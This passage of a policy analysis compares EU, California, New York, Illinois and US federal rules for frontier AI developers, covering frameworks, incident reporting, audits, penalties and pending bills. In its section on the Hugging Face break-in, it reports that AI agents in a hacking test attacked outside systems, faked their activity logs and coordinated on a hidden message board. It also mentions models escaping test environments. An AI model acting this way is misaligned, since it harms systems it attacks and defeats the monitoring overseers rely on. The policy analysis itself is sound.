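In a letter written before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and warned that the credibility of the rules depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, whose organisation helped write the letter, expected the first three to six months, a period ending by early February 2027, to shape enforcement for years.

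It also has a reason to hesitate. In July it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American, so fining either could provoke a similar response. If the fine relied on a disputed reading of Article 2(8), the company could also challenge it in court.

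In November's open letter, non-profit groups and members of the European Parliament called for independent checks on developers' claims and urged the Commission to follow its requests with every further step available, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. An evaluation under Article 92 would be the most useful next step. The Commission has the two companies' written accounts of their safeguards but, as far as is publicly known, has not used its own powers to test whether those accounts are true. Evaluating a model already on sale in the EU would also avoid the dispute about unreleased models and give the Commission the evidence it needs before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk.

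## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The Hugging Face break-in led the European Commission to question OpenAI, but California officials concluded that the company did not have to report it under SB 53, the state law that has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed their own versions, which begin to take effect in January 2027. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but none sets a standard for how safe a model must be. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, although Congress could still preempt the state laws.

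Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote SB 53 without either requirement.

### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. A model with 1 trillion parameters would exceed that threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning. Under the statute, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold.

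Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a short report on each new model that includes details such as its release date and intended uses. However, the act's fines apply only to large developers.

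The revenue test spares small companies much paperwork, but it also leaves out companies that train very large models before they have much revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* names Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, as a possible example.

The act covers only "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

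### A duty to publish and follow a framework

A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal deployment. The company must review the framework every year.

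SB 53 does not specify which tests to run, which results are too dangerous or what a developer must do when a model produces such a result. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

Suppose one company promises not to release a model until two outside laboratories have failed to get past its safeguards, and another promises to apply "safeguards appropriate to the risk". Both promises could satisfy the publication duty. If each company then releases a model after a single weak test, the first has broken the law, but the second probably has not.

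A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The act does not expressly require publication before the company releases a model under the revised framework, so the public might not learn until after the release that the company had relaxed its framework.

### Reports on new models and internal deployment

The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a system card.

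Unlike the EU Code, California does not require developers to give the state a fuller version of the summary they publish. Developers can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

A model that only the developer's staff use does not need a transparency report, but a large developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal deployment. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Developers submit these confidential summaries through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

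The state could learn of a model's risks from these summaries months before its release. But the duty covers only assessments the company has carried out, and the act sets no minimum for them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty of this kind gives companies a reason to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The framework limits this somewhat, because it must explain how the company assesses internal risks, and the company must follow it.

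### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act defines four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
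- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

The first three types of incident under SB 53 require actual harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report the theft within five days under the EU Code but would not have to report it under SB 53, even though the stolen model could be used to cause harm for years.

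The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The act does not require a root cause analysis or a follow-up report, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand further documents. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office does not have to review their reports.

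### Whistleblowers and fines

SB 53 bars developers from punishing a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

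The act's whistleblower provisions protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who comes across a dangerous flaw while working on something else may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of the law, but it is less useful when the danger involves no violation. That could happen often under SB 53, because the act leaves so much to the company's own framework.

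Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, from a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. The same applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum for a company of that size is 3%. Several violations could lead to a larger total, and a lawsuit could embarrass the company or expose internal documents. But the fine alone would rarely give the company enough reason to delay a major release. Unlike the penalties planned in Japan, the fine can apply even if the company has not first disobeyed an order.

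### What New York changes

The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the final law. According to Transformer, it would have banned companies from releasing a model if their own tests showed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would also have covered companies that spent more than $100 million on training compute, whatever their revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the revised version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how closely the revised act follows SB 53. The two laws have the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of an incident, and the New York act no longer bans the release of dangerous models.

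The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot gain time by delaying its determination.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with this office. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the company must renew it every two years or when the information changes materially. The office does not review the model as part of this registration. A company that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day, and registered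 companies share the cost of running the office.

The office can write rules, which may be the most important difference from California. For example, it can consider requiring more information after an incident or asking developers to send it their frameworks. It might also try to require reports on events outside the definition of a critical safety incident, though a developer could dispute whether the act allows this. The office must also agree to any alternative schedule for reports on internal deployment, whereas California lets the developer set the schedule.

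New York's act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in their framework, while California's SB 53 requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York's wording gives the attorney general a better argument against a vague framework, but it still does not set a minimum standard for what the framework must achieve. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Unlike SB 53, the act has no whistleblower provisions.

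### What Illinois adds

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines California's whistleblower protection with New York's 72-hour deadline, registration and higher fines for repeat violations. Developers must send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Registration starts on 1 January 2027, and the duty to have a framework begins a year later.

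From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York do not. Cooley (2026) calls this a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. A company that crosses the revenue or compute threshold later has at least 90 days before the duty applies.

The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The state does not license or assign auditors, so the developer chooses and pays its own. Researchers have studied the effects of this arrangement in other industries.

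The audit checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-deployment summaries and misleading statements. The auditor must describe any material departures from these requirements, explain the reasons for them and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The required audit does not cover the separate section on incident reporting, although the auditor can check whether the company followed the incident procedures in its framework.

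An auditor could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it had promised and never assess whether those tests were adequate. The act does not require the auditor to test the model. A company with a vague framework would also pass an audit more easily than one with a demanding framework, because it would have fewer specific promises to keep.

The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying or even note-taking. These restrictions protect valuable secrets but could make it hard to compare hundreds of pages of test results with what the developer published.

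Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act again refers to a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one in some cases, but the act does not explain how. If officials can see only what the developer chooses to leave in, they will have to rely heavily on the auditor's overall conclusion.

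California has also begun to prepare for outside checks. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors. A California State Assembly committee analysis says the organisations under SB 813 can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. That assessment is closer to a judgement about safety than the Illinois audit is, but SB 53 still does not require developers to hire such an organisation.

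### The first complaint and the incident that did not count

Only California's law has an enforcement record so far. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised serious cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The complaint could have become the first test of the law, but there was no public ruling by early December.

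Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Arnold and Llerena reached a more cautious conclusion in July. The break-in had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, could apply. They thought OpenAI's agents might have deceived the company, but no public evidence showed that the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests meant to elicit deception arguably did not apply. The requirement that the incident show "materially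 increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest to meet.

Later evidence strengthens the case that the incident was reportable. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board they used in secret, and 700 joined the attack. These findings look much more like deception to avoid monitoring. The act's definition of catastrophic risk refers to cyberattacks without human oversight and to models that evade control. A break-in that involved both could reasonably count as evidence of greater risk, even though this one did limited damage.

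The state's reading is also defensible, because almost any advance in hacking ability could otherwise make an incident reportable. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. But a developer has to apply this definition soon after discovering an incident, when it may know little about what its model did or why. Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting law should produce this information, rather than require the developer to have it before the duty to report applies.

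The public still had to rely on what OpenAI agreed to reveal. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. If the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI could have reported it to California in a few sentences, and SB 53 would have given the state no right to demand the missing information.

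Nobody outside the government knows how many incident reports California has received. SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce anonymised annual summaries from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must start publishing similar information about whistleblower reports on the same date. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The published frameworks and system cards show some compliance, but outsiders cannot check whether companies have sent the state their confidential summaries on time.

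### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet.

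Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a suit alleging that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and that its models endanger the public. The deception claim could overlap with SB 53's ban on misleading statements, while the nuisance claim does not depend on an AI-specific law. If the nuisance claim succeeds, a developer could be liable for careless testing even if it followed its own framework, which would go well beyond what SB 53 requires.

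States without frontier AI laws have also used general powers. A coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama has no equivalent of SB 53, but its Attorney General issued a subpoena on 24 August, before California had served its own (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). These powers are most useful after an incident becomes public. They do not solve the problem that SB 53's reporting duty was meant to address, which is that officials may never hear about an incident.

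### Does disclosure discipline developers?

Supporters of these laws treat disclosure as a starting point for regulation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which a government that regulates AI too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

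Publication can also affect companies directly, because the promises in a published framework are now legally binding. Journalists, competitors and employees can compare the framework with what the company does. In the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, a group with no access to OpenAI's internal documents accused the company of a specific breach. A company that weakens its framework must explain the change publicly.

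The case against the approach is that it penalises companies for making specific promises. The attorney general can later accuse a company of breaking any specific promise, while a promise to act "appropriately" carries little legal risk. A company's lawyers would naturally advise it to remove deadlines, numerical thresholds and commitments to stop. If auditors can check only what the company has promised, audits add to this incentive by making it more likely that someone will notice a breach.

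Evidence that this has happened is limited. KQED reported in July that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, had warned that many frontier developers were quietly weakening their commitments. That fits the criticism, but competition could explain it equally well, and companies also had reasons to weaken promises before they became binding. A better test would be to compare successive versions of each framework to see whether companies replaced measurable commitments with vague ones after January 2026.

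Customers could push in the other direction. A bank or government agency choosing between two models might prefer the developer with the more specific framework. But buyers will find it hard to tell whether a threshold is strict or only sounds strict, and most of the people a catastrophic incident would harm are not customers.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company had asked California to toughen SB 53 after the Hugging Face break-in. Stricter rules can help a large company if smaller competitors struggle to afford compliance, but the revenue threshold makes this less of a concern here.

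On 18 November California released proposals that would largely stop letting companies set their own standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and show that they could shut their models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI models to design their successors. The governor's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments, though none is publicly known to have led to a report under SB 53.

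These are recommendations, and the legislature may not adopt them. State standards would make vague promises less of a problem, but California would need people who could write good tests and update them every few months. The legislature could make a smaller change sooner by requiring every framework to include measurable thresholds and state what the company will do when a model reaches them, while letting each company choose the numbers. The attorney general would then have something definite to enforce, and the public could see which companies had set their thresholds too high to matter.

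## US federal policy: from a reporting order to competing bills

President Biden created a federal reporting duty for frontier developers by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. Since then, federal testing has depended on agreements between companies and the government. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills stricter than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Congress had passed none of them.

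### The 2023 order and its end

Congress had not passed an AI law that Biden could use, so his Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute from the Korean War. The act lets the president collect information from companies about the industries that national defence depends on. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

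Developers had to report their current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected the runs and weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red teaming. The order set no passing score and did not let the department delay a release. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters' location and power, which gave officials a way to identify developers that had not reported.

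In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Developers would have reported any qualifying training run they planned for the next six months, then had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau expected the rule to apply to no more than 15 companies. It had not finalized the rule when the order ended.

The public knows very little about what companies reported, because the act generally keeps such information confidential. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel reports, and the bureau ran a pilot survey that year. By most outside estimates, no model released before the revocation had passed 10^26 FLOP, so the reports probably contained more about plans and computing clusters than about test results.

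The Trump administration revoked the order on its first day, as the law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) notes. A president can use an executive order to create a duty in three months, but the next president can end it with a signature. A final Commerce Department rule would have lasted somewhat longer, because repealing it would have required a formal procedure. Critics had also argued that a law about defence production did not authorise general oversight of AI, and no court settled the question. The voluntary part of Biden's policy lasted longer. The testing institute his administration set up survived under a new name and kept its agreements with developers.

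### Testing by agreement

That institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that the two older agreements had new terms to fit the Trump administration's AI plan.

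CAISI can evaluate a model before and after release. Developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part, though Meta was not among the five companies named. As in Britain, participation is voluntary, and no federal law requires companies to wait for the results.

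On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that added a separate arrangement for cyber risk. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for models' cyber abilities. The results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of covered models may choose to give the government up to 30 days' early access. The order also rules out a compulsory licence or clearance before release, according to Mondaq (2026). On 3 August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the White House had taken the next step by inviting AI companies to review its new AI safety framework.

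The cyber benchmarks measure ability directly, unlike a compute threshold. But because they are classified, outsiders cannot tell which models qualify or whether the government treats competing companies alike. If companies offered the full thirty days, that would be far longer than Apollo Research had with OpenAI's Astra.

In September the White House added promises about companies' internal practices. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that includes internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls a "nonbinding accord". The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December.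 Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them, but a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

### How voluntary the arrangements are

All these arrangements are legally voluntary, but the government can make it hard for developers to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the June order "voluntary in form" but stresses how many processes it creates, including a government-managed review period before release. OpenAI had already limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

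The Commerce Department can also use older laws. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, reports that in June the department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If that account is right, the government restricted a developer over weak safeguards without any AI safety statute. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, say the administration's current approach is, in effect, to require approval before release. The June order contradicts this, and no public rule requires approval.

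Informal pressure works quickly, and officials can adapt it to each model. But a company that complies with a request has no formal decision to challenge in court, and the public cannot see what the government asked for or why. A developer with political connections might also get easier terms. These are reasons for legislation even if every major company cooperates.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

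Before the 2026 incidents, some members of Congress already wanted compulsory testing. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties close to California's for companies with revenue above $500 million, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The text published by Trahan's office, *Great American Artificial Intelligence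 Act of 2026* (2026), also provides for independent verification organisations and whistleblower protection.

The sponsors reworked the draft for seven weeks and introduced its frontier safety provisions on 23 July as the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925. The bill divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
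| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on internal deployment, normally every three months |
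| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether safeguards are adequate |

The middle tier would cover some heavily funded companies that fall below California's revenue threshold. But a developer has to meet both the revenue and the spending test, so a well-funded laboratory without a product would still be exempt from the framework duty. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP, only Congress could extend the law to them.

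### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill follows the state laws closely but fills several of their gaps. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. When a developer redacts sensitive passages from a published document, the Under Secretary would receive the full version.

The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly, because a theft of model weights or a loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. The bill does not define "loss of control", but OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that the Hugging Face break-in was not one.

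The maximum penalty for most breaches is $1 million, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion that ignored a duty for a year could owe $365 million, or about 1.8% of its revenue. That is of the same order as the EU's maximum of 3%.

For the very large developers, the bill requires the licensed organisation to check that the company keeps its promises and also to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that only the company's own staff use. The organisation must have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It must report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company cannot edit a report before officials see it. The developer still chooses and hires the organisation, but the Under Secretary can revoke the licence of one that loses its independence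 or approves models that turn out to be unsafe.

The bill defines safeguards as adequate if, with them in place, a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. A model with benefits worth $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. If the chance were 10%, the expected damage would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so two competent assessors could disagree. The standard also allows large benefits for customers to outweigh risks to people who never use the model.

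The bill does not expressly require a company to carry out the assessor's recommendations. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. If they do not, a company could keep its model on the market despite a bad opinion, unless the danger was serious enough for an emergency order.

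### Stopping a model

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that finds such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. In an urgent case, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days before giving the company a chance to respond. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh evidence.

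A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeyed one could go to prison for up to ten years. Unlike officials under Japan's 2026 plan, the Secretary would not have to start with a recommendation. The power would also cover models still in development, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

The threshold for using this power is high, however. The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as California does, but an order also requires the risk to be present or impending, which officials may find hard to show before anything has gone wrong. The bill does not require approval before release, so an order could come too late to stop the release of an open-weight model.

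The bill would also make these orders the only way for any part of the government, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies would get a hearing, written reasons and access to a court. The government could no longer use export licences or informal demands to address such a risk, although it could still argue that an export restriction was for another purpose.

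### Competing proposals in the Senate and the House

The FRONTIER Act made little progress in its first months and was still pending in committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor, wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

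In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would impose a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. A duty of care would allow officials to object to an unreasonable safety decision even if the company had followed its own framework, but it would also leave more for courts to decide. The negotiators had not agreed who would run the tests and had published no text by mid-September.

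Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of those talks and released her own framework on 7 October. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards, and the government and outside groups would test models continuously. A committee aide suggested that government experts could test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside testers could check for deception and escapes from test environments. Developers would have to report safety incidents, including unsafe cases of a model improving itself without human instruction. The framework is a set of principles, and Cantwell had not yet decided on penalties.

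After the November midterms, legislators published stricter proposals. Hashim and colleagues compared three of them on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The July bill and the September draft in the table show how quickly the proposals changed.

| Proposal | Who would check models | Power to stop a model | Stricter state laws |
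| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Licensed private organisations, for the largest developers | Emergency orders | Overrides those on disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, September | Not agreed | Government can block release | Overrides state AI laws |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Survive |
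| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release | Survive |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Release requires approval | Survive |

Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties in early December. Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill. The SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for some unintended acts of their models and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. But most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, by which time companies may have replaced their current models several times.

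None of these proposals is close to becoming law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Cantwell could again chair the committee that would handle a Senate bill. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Amodei's outline and the charge of regulatory capture

Some developers now ask for rules like these. In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law for frontier developers in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

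The waiting period is the least familiar part. Most of the duties described so far apply when a company releases a model, but a model can speed up the company's own research before outsiders have access to it. A delay would give evaluators time to find problems before the company used the model to develop the next one. The law would need a workable definition of "much stronger", and inspectors would need to see how a company uses its models internally. Otherwise a developer could raise a model's abilities in small steps and never trigger the wait.

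David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because the largest companies can most easily afford compliance, and a company that helps write the standards can choose ones it already meets. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, and one would expect such support from competitors if the rules protected them all.

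But they would also give the same support if they were worried about the risks and none could slow down alone without falling behind. The details matter more than the motives. A waiting period would hold back the leaders most, since they have the strongest models, and would give followers time to catch up. In the July FRONTIER Act, the most expensive duty falls only on companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The charge would be stronger against a licence required of every new developer, or against a law that let the leading companies pick their own assessors without government supervision.

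### Whether federal law should override the states

Preemption was the most disputed part of the June draft. Supporters argue that developers should not have to follow up to 50 sets of rules for a product they sell nationwide. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the July bill as a national framework. Lori Trahan's office (2026) criticised a California law on summaries of training data because it applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. The federal government also has classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no state can match.

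The argument that differing state rules are costly is weaker for frontier safety laws than for AI laws in general, because the three state laws are so similar that a developer can meet most of their duties with one set of documents. The differences would matter more if states adopted conflicting safety standards, which may happen if California carries out its governor's November proposals.

Opponents of federal preemption think it would take away protections that already exist. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" because states have acted on technology while Congress has stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the laws it replaces. Republican Representative Chip Roy also opposed preemption,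 calling it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The July bill addressed part of this criticism. It would override only state requirements for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, it is aimed at laws like the three state acts. General laws would still apply, so California could probably continue its public nuisance claim against OpenAI. The group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases.

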